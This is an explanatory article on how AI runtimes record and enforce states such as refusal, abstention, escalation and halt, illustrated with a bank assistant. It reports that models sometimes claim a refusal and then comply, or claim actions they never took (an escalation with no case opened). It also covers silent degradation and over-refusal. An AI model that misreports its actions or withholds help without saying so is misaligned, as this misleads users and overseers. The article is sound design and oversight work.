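# Governance states for AI systems: answering, holding back, refusing and handing over

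## The ways an AI system can hold back, and why they need separate names

An AI assistant built on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, does not always give people what they ask for. It may give part of an answer, ask a question, say it does not know, or decline because a rule forbids the reply. The software around the model may also pass the request to another model, hand the decision to a person, or stop a task midway. These choices matter more in agents, which can take actions such as moving money or deleting files, because a wrong decision to go ahead has effects outside the conversation.

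An AI system can hold back for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different next step from the user, though people often call them all refusals. If the system doesn't know the answer, the user can try another source. If it isn't allowed to help, the user can drop the request or ask for something permitted. If the decision isn't the system's to make, the user has to wait for a person who can make it. If something broke, the user can try again. A user who mistakes one reason for another may waste time retrying a forbidden request, or give up after a server fault and miss an answer that was available a minute later.

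*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, so the same term covers doubtful facts and dangerous requests. The survey separates three reasons for abstaining: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model lacks confidence in its reply, or the query or reply conflicts with human values. Its formal definition scores each reason between 0 and 1 and merges the scores into a single number, where 1 means that the system abstains fully. This is a reasonable way to study when a system should stay silent, but the merged number does not show which reason applied, and the user needs to know that.

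Refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to prohibition also seem to look similar inside models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one template, a prompt asks for the phone number of someone who does not exist, another asks for the private number of a real person, and two nearly identical controls call for a normal reply. The team measured how a model's internal activity shifted between each control and the matching refusal. The two shifts had similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Features specific to ignorance or to prohibition emerged mainly in the later layers. The six models were small, though the shared direction also appeared in two more recent ones. If the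 pattern is general, it helps explain why the two kinds of refusal read so alike.

Refusals often give no reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, and in 77% they replied without doing what the user asked. Of those refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, 6% to policy and 1% to a lack of ability, while the other 23% gave no reason. Unexplained refusals were most common in three older models, including GPT-4o, but a user who gets one has to guess what to do next.

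### What the model writes and what the software does

The model is only one part of the system. The runtime is the software that runs the model in use, passes requests to it, checks them, and releases, changes or stops what comes out. When an assistant "makes a transfer", the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, and other software carries it out. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers building on Claude, describes how Claude stops generating, the developer's code runs the tool, and the result goes back to Claude. If the model writes "I have cancelled the payment", the statement is therefore true only if the runtime cancelled the payment.

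Li and colleagues found that models in plain chat also often stated a refusal and then did the task, or agreed to do it and then didn't. They therefore coded what each reply delivered and ignored any stated refusal or agreement.

A governance state is an explicit, recorded condition of the runtime that fixes what kind of response the system may give now and who decides next. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that act in the physical world, places a governance layer between an agent's intention and its execution. The layer's state has four parts: the active policies, the current context (including who holds authority), the observations so far, and any interventions under way, such as approvals or interruptions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also places governance in the runtime, but for business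 software. Its architecture limits what an agent may do and leaves what the model writes to the model's training.

Many runtimes include a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or outputs and flags those that may break a policy. A refusal can therefore come from the classifier or the main model, and the difference matters to any software that has to react. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier stop arrives with a label that marks it as a refusal, while a refusal that Claude writes arrives as ordinary text. Without the label, the runtime has in effect entered a state without recording it. In the sample that Li and colleagues collected, written refusals outnumbered reported safety-filter blocks by nearly forty to one, so a log of filter blocks alone would have missed almost all the refusals.

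A technical error, such as a timeout or a crashed server, is not a governance state, because it reflects no decision about the request. Retrying usually fixes it. The runtime still has to distinguish errors from decisions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) does this with four outcomes for an agent's action: Executed, Blocked, PendingApproval and Failed. "Blocked" means that policy denied the action, while "Failed" means that the system could not complete a step the policy requires.

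Deployed systems can present a refusal as a technical failure, or a technical failure as a refusal. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues tried, a safety filter's decision reached them as an error message. Anthropic avoids this by returning classifier refusals as successful replies, but according to its documentation, monitoring that tracks only error rates will then miss them. The opposite confusion can arise under the rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. When a classifier declines a request and the backup model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal back, along with the name of a model to retry. A careful developer can recover, but a user who sees only the refusal will mistake a traffic problem for a prohibition. Replies cut off by a length limit also need their own label, since they can look as if the system held something back on purpose.

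### The eight states

In an answer, the system gives the user what they asked for as well as it can. In a restrained answer, it still helps, but for reasons of safety or authority it deliberately leaves out part of what they asked for. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, includes an example (OpenAI, 2025). A user wants to propose a partnership to a company and asks for its employees' emails, home addresses and social security numbers. A flat refusal counts as a violation, and in the approved reply the assistant says it won't share the private data and suggests another way to make contact.

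An AI system that gives a restrained answer has to tell the user that it has left something out. Making a response worse on purpose without telling the user is called silent degradation, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules it out. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be transparent that it is not helping.

A system asks a clarifying question to get missing information before it answers or acts. Abstention means declining to answer because the system does not know or cannot tell, a narrower sense than the one Wen and colleagues use. The user can usually answer a clarifying question, but usually cannot remove the reason for an abstention.

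Refusal means declining because a rule forbids the response, whether or not the system could give it. Fallback means passing a declined request to another, usually less capable, model. Companies also use the word more loosely. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call GPT-5.4 mini a fallback for paying users who reach the usage limit of a larger model. That switch is not a fallback in the sense that matters for governance, because it rations computing power and no request has been declined.

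Escalation hands a decision to a person or body with more authority or knowledge. A halt stops an agent's work and leaves the task in a safe condition. The definition includes the safe condition because an agent that merely stops may leave a file half written.

Designers of agent software have drawn up other lists. Tallam argues that existing authorization engines, which return only "allow" or "deny", are too crude for agents, and proposes six interventions: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), the runtime may allow an action, seek more evidence, hold it for approval, deny it, defer it under uncertainty, or only record it. The lists only partly overlap, and neither includes fallback. Holding an action for approval is an escalation, seeking evidence resembles asking a clarifying question, and rolling back is one way to make a halt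 safe.

### The failure boundary

The failure boundary of a state is the point at which the state stops keeping its promise, either because the runtime entered it wrongly or because the runtime did not enter it when it should have. Four questions locate it:

- What does the state promise the user?
- What happens if the runtime enters it wrongly?
- What happens if the runtime misses it?
- Who notices, and who pays?

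*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) examines the second and third in a small model with three outputs: YES (act), NO (block) and TBD (defer). A false YES may set off an unauthorized action, a false NO may block a valid one, and a missed TBD hides uncertainty from the rest of the workflow. The model was slightly worse at recognizing when to defer than when to act or block. On 44,597 test cases, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.80 for TBD, 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO.

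Chandrasekaran also suggests that failing to defer when needed can be worse than deferring needlessly, since a needless deferral usually just triggers a review. That assumes a reviewer is free and waiting does little harm. Neither may be true for a customer whose rent is due today. Anthropic makes the general point in its constitution that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

The first three questions have fairly general answers.

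| State | Promise | Entered wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The full reply, as good as the system can make it | A false or harmful reply, or an unauthorized action | The user goes without available help |
| Restrained answer | All that is safe to give, with the gap in plain view | The user loses harmless detail | Dangerous or confidential detail gets out |
| Clarifying question | The system needs this information to proceed | Delay and annoyance | The system guesses, and may act on the guess |
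| Abstention | The system does not know or cannot tell | The user loses a sound answer | A confident invention |
| Refusal | A rule forbids this, and retrying will not help | Over-refusal: a harmless request fails | The system breaks the rule |
| Fallback | Another model answers, and the user can see which | A weaker reply to a harmless request | The user gets nothing, though another model could safely help |
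| Escalation | Someone with authority will decide, and the action waits | Queues, and reviewers who stop reading closely | The system takes a decision that belongs to a person |
| Halt | Work has stopped in a safe condition | A legitimate task stays unfinished | The agent carries on and the damage grows |

### A bank's assistant

Who notices a failure and who bears its consequences depend on where the system is used. For example, a bank might have an assistant that answers customers' questions and can make transfers.

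A customer asks for the daily transfer limit, and the assistant gives it. If the figure is out of date, the customer finds out when a payment fails, and the bank handles the complaint. The customer then asks how the bank spots fraud. The assistant explains that the bank looks for unusual payments, and says that it is withholding the amounts and patterns that trigger a check. An honest customer will notice and be irritated if the assistant withholds too much, but if it reveals too much, a fraudster could learn how to avoid the checks, and possibly nobody would notice until other customers lost money.

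The customer now wants to send $200 to a sister. The customer has two accounts, so the assistant asks which one to use. If it had guessed wrong, the customer might have learned of the mistake days later, from an overdraft fee. The assistant should not also ask for details the bank already has, because Anthropic's constitution lists needless questions on simple tasks as a fault of overcautious assistants.

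The assistant abstains when asked when the money will clear, because in this case that depends on the receiving bank, whose systems it cannot see. An invented time would sound more helpful, but it would harm the sister, who never used the assistant, if she had planned her rent around it.

The customer then asks to open an account in the sister's name. The assistant could fill in the form, but the bank's rules forbid it, so this is a refusal. If the assistant said "I'm unable to do that right now", the customer would think it was a fault and try again the next day. The bank can easily overlook a wrongful refusal if its dashboard counts only errors, even though the mistake is obvious to the customer.

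Later the customer pastes in a suspicious text message and asks how the scam works. The safety classifier flags the request as possible help with cybercrime, and the runtime passes it to a less capable model, which gives a less detailed explanation. The flag is a false alarm, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger its cyber category. Anthropic's interface gives the developer the name of the model that answered, but the customer learns of the switch only if the bank tells them.

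When a customer asks a bank's AI assistant to transfer $9,000 to a new payee abroad, the request goes to the fraud team. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample rule that escalates any payment above a set amount. The rule is fixed, so applying it needs no judgment from a language model. If the bank sets the amount too low, honest customers wait and analysts start approving transfers without looking, but if it sets the amount too high, someone may lose their savings to fraud. Whatever the amount, the assistant may write "I have passed this to our fraud team" when the runtime has opened no case, leaving the customer waiting for a decision that nobody at the bank knows they have to make.

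Suppose the analyst approves. The runtime moves the money from savings to the checking account, and then the connection to the payment network drops. The dropped connection is a technical error, but what the runtime does next is a matter of governance. If it retries without checking, it may pay twice. If it gives up, the customer's money sits in the wrong account with no explanation. So it halts, which means it sends nothing further, checks whether the payment went out, returns the money to savings if it did not, and tells the customer what it has done. If a halt like this fails, the customer will probably be the first to notice, from an incorrect balance.

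## How a state is recorded and enforced in software

When the bank's assistant halts a transfer, other programs have to respond. The payment service must send nothing further, the customer's app must show the right message, and the bank's log must record a deliberate stop rather than a crash. These programs can't reliably detect the halt from a sentence such as "I've stopped the transfer for now", because a model can phrase the same decision in many ways, and a program that searches for key phrases will miss some and misread others.

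The runtime therefore needs to store the state as a typed value, which is one item from a fixed list, such as `halted` or `refused`. Programs can compare typed values exactly, and a developer can decide in advance how to handle each one. The sentence still matters because it is all the customer sees, but it should follow from the value.

### What a refusal looks like to a program

When a safety classifier declines a request, Anthropic's interface for developers sets a field called `stop_reason` to `refusal`. The developer's program still receives HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success, which means only that the server handled the request. Other documented values of `stop_reason` include `end_turn` for a natural finish, `max_tokens` for a reply that hit its length limit, and `tool_use` when Claude calls a tool for the program to run.

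A second field, `stop_details`, gives the refusal's category and an explanation. The category is a typed value, and Anthropic lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. A program can use the category to decide what to do next. For instance, Anthropic recommends no backup model for reasoning-extraction refusals and tells developers to change the prompt. The category also affects billing. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but only in the three categories where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the cyber harm and general categories.

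The explanation is a sentence for people to read. Its wording can change, so Anthropic tells developers to display it rather than have programs interpret it.

Both the category and the explanation can be null, meaning empty, when a refusal fits none of the named categories. Anthropic describes this as a normal, permanent value. A program that detects refusals by checking for a category will miss these cases, and one that treats null as missing data may keep requesting a reason that does not exist. It is safer to detect the refusal from `stop_reason` and use the category only to choose a response. The bank also needs a message for refusals that come without a reason.

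A refusal can arrive before any output or partway through a reply, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any output that came before it. If the app shows text as the model writes it, the stop reason arrives only after the text, so a customer may already have read half an explanation that the app should remove. In an agent, the unfinished output can include a request to use a tool, and a runtime that acts on such requests as they appear could start a payment before the refusal arrives.

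Classifier stops are only one of three formats in which Anthropic returns refusals. If the input fails a validation or copyright check, the program gets a 400 error, the web's code for a faulty request. If Claude itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text. A program that checks only one format misses the others:

- Error monitoring catches the 400 errors but neither of the other formats.
- A check of `stop_reason` catches classifier stops, but a written refusal normally ends with `end_turn`, just as an answer does.
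- A search for phrases such as "I can't help" may catch written refusals, but a classifier stop that comes before any output has no text to search.

Written refusals were by far the most common kind in the sample that Li and colleagues collected, so the lack of a typed value matters most for them. One remedy is to give the main model a tool for declining, so that it records the refusal before explaining it. Another is to have a second model label each reply, though some labels will be wrong.

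Refusal signals also vary between products from the same company. When developers submit requests in a batch, Anthropic returns refused ones as `succeeded`. In its Managed Agents product, which is in beta, a refused turn can carry the stop reason `end_turn`, and on some refused turns `stop_details` is null. Anthropic tells developers to check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either indicates a refusal. A developer who copied a refusal check from one product to the other could count refused turns as finished work.

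### Permitted moves between states

A list of states is not enough, because the runtime also has to know which state may follow which. A state machine is a set of states together with the permitted moves between them, and software can reject any move that is not on the list. Some states are terminal, which means that they end the request. Others wait for somebody to act. The eight states could fit together like this:

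| State | Effect on the request | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Ends it | A new request |
| Restrained answer | Ends it | A new request |
| Clarifying question | Waits for the user | Any state once the user replies, or closure if nobody does |
| Abstention | Usually ends it | Escalation, if a person may know more |
| Refusal | Usually ends it | Fallback, if the rules allow another model to try |
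| Fallback | Passes it on | Whatever state the other model's reply calls for |
| Escalation | Waits for a reviewer | The action if the reviewer approves, a refusal if not, a halt if time runs out |
| Halt | Ends the task | A fresh start, after someone has checked what was left behind |

The most important moves are the ones the table leaves out and so does not allow. An escalated transfer must not go ahead without the reviewer's decision, however confident the model becomes. A refusal must not become an answer just because the customer repeats the request. Waiting states also need a deadline, or a transfer could sit in a queue indefinitely while the customer assumes it went through.

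Anthropic has a rule of this kind for conversations. After a classifier refusal, the developer's program must remove or rephrase the message that triggered it, or clear the history. Otherwise, the refusals continue. For example, if a customer's question about a scam sets off a false alarm, the assistant could then also refuse to give their balance.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a more detailed state machine for human review. A case starts as suspended, then moves through pending review, assigned and under review. It then becomes approved, rejected or timed out, and finally resumed or terminated. The software checks every move against a table of allowed moves and raises an error for any other, such as a jump from pending review straight to approved. Separating "pending review" from "assigned" lets the bank see whether a case is delayed because its reviewer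 is slow or because it has no reviewer. Separating "timed out" from "rejected" prevents the bank from telling a customer that an analyst rejected a payment nobody had looked at.

States also have to be preserved when tasks pass between systems built by different companies. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for passing tasks between agents, gives each task a state. A task may be working or waiting for input, for example, and it may end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The "input required" state corresponds closely to a clarifying question, and the protocol distinguishes rejected tasks from failed ones. But it has no state for abstention. An agent that replies "I could not find out when the money will clear" would probably mark the task as completed, and the agent that asked would have to read the text to learn that it got no answer.

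### How governance designs divide up the decisions

Access-control software faced a version of this problem long before language models. XACML, the industry body OASIS's standard for writing access rules, has four possible decisions: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. "Not applicable" means that no rule covers the request, and "indeterminate" means that the software could not finish evaluating the rules, perhaps because a fact it needed was missing. Neither of these two results permits or denies the request, so the program that enforces the decision needs its own rule for handling them.

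Three designs from 2026 extend such lists to AI agents. All three have prototypes, but the published results come from tests, not deployments.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* stays closest to the older standard. Its policy engine returns Allow, Deny or Approve, where Approve means a person must agree first. The engine denies any request that no policy covers, so it doesn't need a "not applicable" result. Each decision can come with obligations, such as removing personal data or writing a log entry. The decision and its obligations together determine which of the design's four outcomes the runtime reports. For example, an allowed action counts as executed only if its obligations succeed.

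When several policies match the same request, the engine follows the one with the highest priority. If priorities are equal, Deny overrides Approve and Approve overrides Allow. A high-priority Allow can therefore override a lower-priority Deny, so a bank that assumes its prohibitions always take precedence could allow a request it meant to deny because one policy has the wrong priority.

The UPA prototype gave the expected decision in all nine of its basic test cases and in 94.1% of 1,400 scenarios from banking, healthcare and five other fields. About 83 decisions were wrong, but that total is a poor measure of safety unless we know how many of the errors were Allow decisions. The benchmark has four correct outcomes, including both "Deny" and "Reject", although the engine can return only three decisions. The median decision took about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 policies to search and 17 with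 5,000.

Tallam's design gives the runtime more ways to let an agent carry on. Its six interventions work as follows:

- Pause holds the agent until some condition is true, with an optional time limit.
- Escalate sends the decision to a person or system with more authority, which may reply with any of the six.
- Narrow lets the agent continue with fewer permissions.
- Modify rewrites the proposed action before it takes effect.
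- Defer waits for a condition until a deadline, then decides again.
- Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and reverses what it can.

Denial is not on the list because Tallam treats it as a pause that never ends. This gives a waiting state and a final state the same value. An app that reads "paused" would tell a refused customer to wait for a decision that will never come, so a bank using the design should add a separate value for refusal.

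The runtime can intervene at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final log entry. The most important is just before an action takes effect, because that is the last chance to stop the action without having to undo anything. Agent software generally lets a runtime step in there, but Tallam notes that little of it allows this at the planning stage. That makes it harder to catch a harmful plan made up of individually permitted steps, such as changing a payee's details and then paying them.

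Tallam also applies the design to a bank. Because the bank cannot quietly reverse an executed payment, every transfer needs approval before it goes out. Taken literally, this rule would require approval even for the $200 transfer to the customer's sister. The design can include a threshold for approval, but the bank has to set it.

In Tallam's tests, the software worked out an agent's permissions correctly for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, in which one party passes some of its authority to the next. Decisions took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average. Tallam simulated the agent and the systems around it, so the results show that the logic works and is fast. It is not yet known whether the software stops a real agent from causing harm.

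Seck's system is for institutions that have to justify their decisions, such as a health insurer ruling on an appeal. It records each decision separately from how much review the decision gets. One field holds the ruling, such as overturning or upholding a denial of treatment. Another holds one of four tiers: auto, spot check, gate or hold. Auto and spot-check decisions take effect, though reviewers look at a sample of the spot-checked ones. Gate and hold suspend the case for a person to review. For insurance appeals, Seck also forbids the model to give "gate" or "hold" as its ruling, so that it can't avoid a hard decision by passing the case on without a ruling.

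A language model chooses the tier, but the software prevents it from going below the institution's default and fixes the tier once it is chosen. A persuasive letter from a doctor therefore cannot cancel a review the system has already ordered. However, a case sent to review by mistake also stays there until a person deals with it, even if new evidence makes the case simple.

Seck tested the system on 11 insurance appeals against two ordinary prompting methods that had the same documents. Seck reports 10 correct rulings for the system and 6 and 5 for the prompting methods, but the case-by-case results show one fewer for each: 9, 5 and 4. Both of the system's errors went to a person before taking effect. Seck emphasizes that the prompting methods' errors had no such check, but those methods had no review step. The system also sent 7 of the 11 cases to a person, and seven cases picked at random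 would include both errors 38% of the time. The test is too small to show that the system can identify which of its rulings are doubtful.

### When a check cannot finish

Suppose a bank's fraud-checking service goes down on a Friday evening. A runtime that fails open lets transfers through unchecked. Customers can transfer money as usual, but the bank won't notice if a thief empties an account, and a thief who can overload the service can bypass the check at will. A runtime that fails closed blocks transfers until the service is back, which stops theft but also stops legitimate payments, such as rent due that night.

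Tallam's design fails closed by default, but it also lets a bank decide which checks must finish before an action and which can finish afterwards, and roll the action back if they fail. Checking afterwards suits actions the bank can undo, such as saving a draft payment, but not a transfer abroad. The bank could therefore keep answering questions about balances during the outage and block only the transfers.

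Whichever rule applies, the runtime should record a failed check rather than a refusal. Otherwise, the customer may reasonably conclude that the bank suspects them of fraud.

Failing closed blocks more harmless requests when the checks are slow. In the prototype of *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a tool that finds and removes personal data added about 2.4 seconds to each request on average, and one request in twenty took longer than 4.1 seconds. A simpler scanner for passwords and access keys added less than a hundredth of a millisecond. If the bank's runtime timed out after four seconds while checking for personal data and failed closed, at least one harmless request in twenty would fail. The figures are preliminary, but they show why a bank should measure how long its checks take before it decides what happens when they time out.

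Blocking the agent is also the wrong default when the agent's action protects people. One of the paper's sample policies lets a fraud-detection agent put a temporary hold on a transaction if the fraud risk is high and the transaction data have passed validation. If the validation service is down, no policy permits the hold, so the engine denies it. The suspicious payment may then go through because the system failed closed. A sample policy for a gas terminal has the same weakness, because it lets the agent stop a transfer of liquefied gas after a leak only if the leak sensor has been validated. In both cases it would be safer to permit the protective step on weaker evidence and require approval to reverse it. The terminal policy already requires a supervisor's approval to restart the gas.

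### When the reply and the state disagree

Even a correctly recorded state can get lost when a model turns it into prose. *F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) addresses this problem in a system for retail managers, who might ask whether a price cut will raise sales. Three statistical methods estimate the effect, and the software compares the estimates and returns "recommend", "do not recommend" or "abstain". A language model then explains the result.

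For one kind of price cut in data from 45 Walmart stores, the three methods estimated gains of about $17,000, $40,000 and $103,000 in a store's weekly sales. All three are positive, but they are far apart and the lowest is very uncertain, so the software abstains. A model given these numbers could easily write that the manager should expect a gain of about $40,000 a week. That would sound reasonable, but it would give the manager advice when the software had abstained.

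Dey's prompt forbids this, but the system does not rely on the prompt. After the model writes its reply, a verifier written in ordinary code checks the status of the latest tool result. If the status is an abstention, an error or "no solution" and the reply does not acknowledge it, the verifier replaces the reply with a refusal based on the recorded status.

In a test with 24 questions, eight produced an abstention or an error, and all eight final replies preserved it. This is encouraging, but eight cases are few, and the test measured the model and the verifier together, so it doesn't show how often the model alone would have dropped the status. The verifier also checks only the latest tool result, so it might miss an abstention followed by a successful call on another question.

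A recorded state can be wrong even when the reply reports it faithfully. Dey also ran 180 simulations, and in 30 of them a hidden factor misled all three statistical methods in the same way. The software recommended action in all 30, although the true effect was zero. The verifier does not catch this kind of error, because the reply matches the record.

Dey's verifier catches replies that leave out a recorded state. The bank's assistant would also need a check for replies that announce a state the runtime never entered, such as a claim to have alerted the fraud team when no case exists. The runtime could allow only a template to announce an escalation, fill in the case number from the fraud team's system, and block the announcement if there is no number.

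Information can also get lost on the way to the model. When Tallam's runtime modifies an action, it returns the new version to the agent as though it were the original. If a customer asks to send $500 and the runtime cuts the amount to $200 to stay within a limit, the model may report that $200 was sent without being able to explain why. The runtime should pass the reason along with the change to avoid unintentional silent degradation.

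Programs that grade replies also need to read the state. Dey had another model score the relevance of an assistant's replies. When the grader counted a missing recommendation as evasion, the replies averaged 0.80 out of 1, and only 0.44 on questions that asked for the best way to reach a sales target. The data were insufficient for all of those questions, and the system had rightly abstained. When the grader accepted a justified abstention as relevant, the same replies scored 1.00. Tuning an assistant to the first score would train it to give advice it could not support.

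### The audit record

A customer may complain weeks later that the bank refused a payment for no reason. To answer, the bank needs to know which state the runtime entered, under which rule and on whose authority. An ordinary log may not contain this, because developers write logs mainly to find bugs and choose what to include as they go.

Tallam proposes a fixed record for every decision. It contains the chain of people and agents who passed on the authority to act, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, and a report from each system that had to carry it out. It also has identifiers that link it to related records, and a digital signature. The reports are needed because a decision to block a payment does not prove that the payment system blocked it. The links let an investigator distinguish a missing record from a case where nothing happened.

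Each record can include a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous record. If someone alters or deletes an earlier record, the codes no longer match, which makes the tampering visible. Seck's system links its records this way and logs the software's choice of each next step before that step runs, so the log cannot be an account written afterwards.

A chained log cannot by itself reveal a deletion at its end, because no later record contains a hash of the missing one. Tallam deleted one record at random from a chained log in each of 2,000 trials, and the chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, missing those at the end. This is a serious gap for a bank, since someone hiding a mistake would often want to delete the newest entry. When Tallam also stored a regular, separate confirmation of the latest record, the system caught every deletion.

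Tallam's record has no field for the reply the user saw, so the bank would have to store the reply with the decision. Otherwise it could prove that the runtime escalated the $9,000 transfer, but not whether the assistant told the customer to wait or said the money had been sent.

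## How the runtime chooses a state

The runtime's choice of state depends on whether the rules permit the request, whether the system knows enough to handle it, and whether the decision belongs to somebody else. A single confidence score that makes the system hold back whenever it is low can't cover all three. The bank's assistant can fill in the form for the sister's account but has to refuse, and it has to escalate the $9,000 transfer even if it is certain of every detail. Of the customer's requests, only the question about when the money will clear depends on what the assistant knows.

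Permission can also depend on a score, such as a safety classifier's estimate of how likely a request is to break a policy. That score needs its own threshold, which depends partly on how common harmful requests are. Confidence in the answer should never offset the score, because an accurate answer can do more harm than a wrong one, as when someone asks how to get past the bank's fraud checks.

### The order of the checks

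A request can fail several checks at once, and the order then determines what the customer hears. Suppose the assistant looks for missing details before it checks permission. It asks which account should fund the sister's new account, the customer looks up the number, and only then does the assistant say that the bank forbids the whole thing. A sensible order for the bank would be:

1. If a rule forbids the request, refuse.
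2. If a detail is missing that the customer can supply, ask for it, then go back to step 1.
3. If a rule reserves the decision for a person, escalate.
4. Otherwise, compare the costs of answering, abstaining and escalating.

The runtime returns to step 1 because a new detail can change how the rules apply. "Send some money to my sister" raises no concern until the customer names an amount above the daily limit. The runtime checks for missing details before escalation because the amount determines whether the fraud team has to see the payment, and an analyst can't do much with an incomplete request. It checks confidence last so that a high score can't override a review that the rules require.

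### Chow's rule

Step 4 has a well-known solution when the only choices are to answer or abstain. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on checks and other business documents. If the print was poor, the machine could guess the character or reject it. Chow's paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), assigns each outcome a penalty, which is highest for a mistake, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading.

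Suppose the system receives a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error, and c for abstaining. If its answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. This is no greater than the penalty for abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, or p ≥ 1 − c. If abstaining is penalized a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be right.

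An error in estimating p does damage only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with the same 80% threshold, under which probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

A single cost for all errors is often too simple. Chow noted that reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9, presumably because a stray asterisk in an amount is easier to spot. Likewise, the bank's assistant does more harm by misstating an overdraft fee than a branch's opening hours, so the bank could use a higher threshold for fees. The cost of abstaining can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a value of c for each case.

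### Adding a person

Escalation adds a third choice. Let L be the cost of an error, k the cost of asking a person, and q the probability that the person gets it wrong. Answering costs (1 − p)L, abstaining costs c, and escalating costs k + qL, because the bank pays for both the person's time and their mistakes.

Suppose L = 100, c = 10 and k = 4. The best choice depends on how good the person is:

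| Choice | Cost | If q = 0.03 | If q = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | (1 − p) × 100 | Cheapest if p is above 0.93 | Cheapest if p is above 0.90 |
| Abstain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Escalate | 4 + 100q | 7 | 12 |

With an error rate of 3%, escalation has a loss of 7, which is lower than abstention's loss of 10, so the assistant should answer if p is above 0.93 and otherwise ask the person. With an error rate of 8%, escalation's loss rises to 12, so the assistant should answer if p is above 0.90 and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Escalation and abstention have equal losses at an error rate of 6%.

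Higher stakes don't automatically make handing over to a person the better choice. If an error costs 1,000 and the other figures stay the same, even the better reviewer costs 4 + 30 = 34, because the reviewer's mistakes also cost more. Abstaining still costs 10, although in practice it would often cost more when a lot depends on the answer. The $9,000 transfer goes to the fraud team regardless of these calculations.

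### Learning when to defer

The calculation above uses one error rate for the person, but people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer detection model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A fixed threshold would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the model should keep them.

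Learning to defer trains the model on the final result of the whole system, including the person's decisions. The model learns to hand a case to the person when the person is likely to do better. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is equally good on every case.

Madras and colleagues tested this on patients' health records and on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. They simulated the person with a second model that had extra information. In one test, they made the simulated person unreliable by flipping 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients, and the system learned to defer less on those groups and more on the others. On the defendants' records, the best combinations of the model and the simulated person were more accurate than either alone, even though the simulated person was less accurate overall than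 the model.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a single classifier that can either predict a label or defer to a person. Training always rewards the correct label, and also rewards deferring on examples the person got right. With unlimited data, the trained classifier defers exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as its best guess.

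A simpler method estimates the model's confidence and the person's separately and gives the case to whichever is higher. But the model then uses its limited capacity on cases the person will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with joint training on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with a simulated person whose labels came from real annotators and were right about 95% of the time. Joint training raised the accuracy of the whole system from 95.1% to 96.3%.

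However, the jointly trained system passed 48% of the photographs to the person, against 21% for the simpler method. Per 1,000 photographs, that is 12 fewer errors for 278 more reviews. At the prices used above, avoiding those errors saves 1,200 and the extra reviews cost about 1,112, a net gain of only about 88. The system was trained without a price for reviews, although the method allows one. A bank that left this price out could overload its fraud team for a small gain in accuracy.

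Deferral can also make a system less fair. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag had a classifier look for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. It wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. For the simulated person, the gap was 3 points. When the simpler method combined the two, the gap grew to 45 points. A bank would therefore have to test the combined system even if it had already tested the model and the analysts.

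Both studies simulated the person, and a bank would find real data harder to get. It has analysts' decisions only for the transfers it already escalates, so it can't tell how well they would do on the rest. It may also never learn whether a transfer they blocked was legitimate. Analysts also change jobs, learn and get tired, but the system is trained as if their mistakes will stay the same. Researchers have begun to address this last problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

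### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe the performance of a system that sometimes abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the bank's assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5% (40/800).

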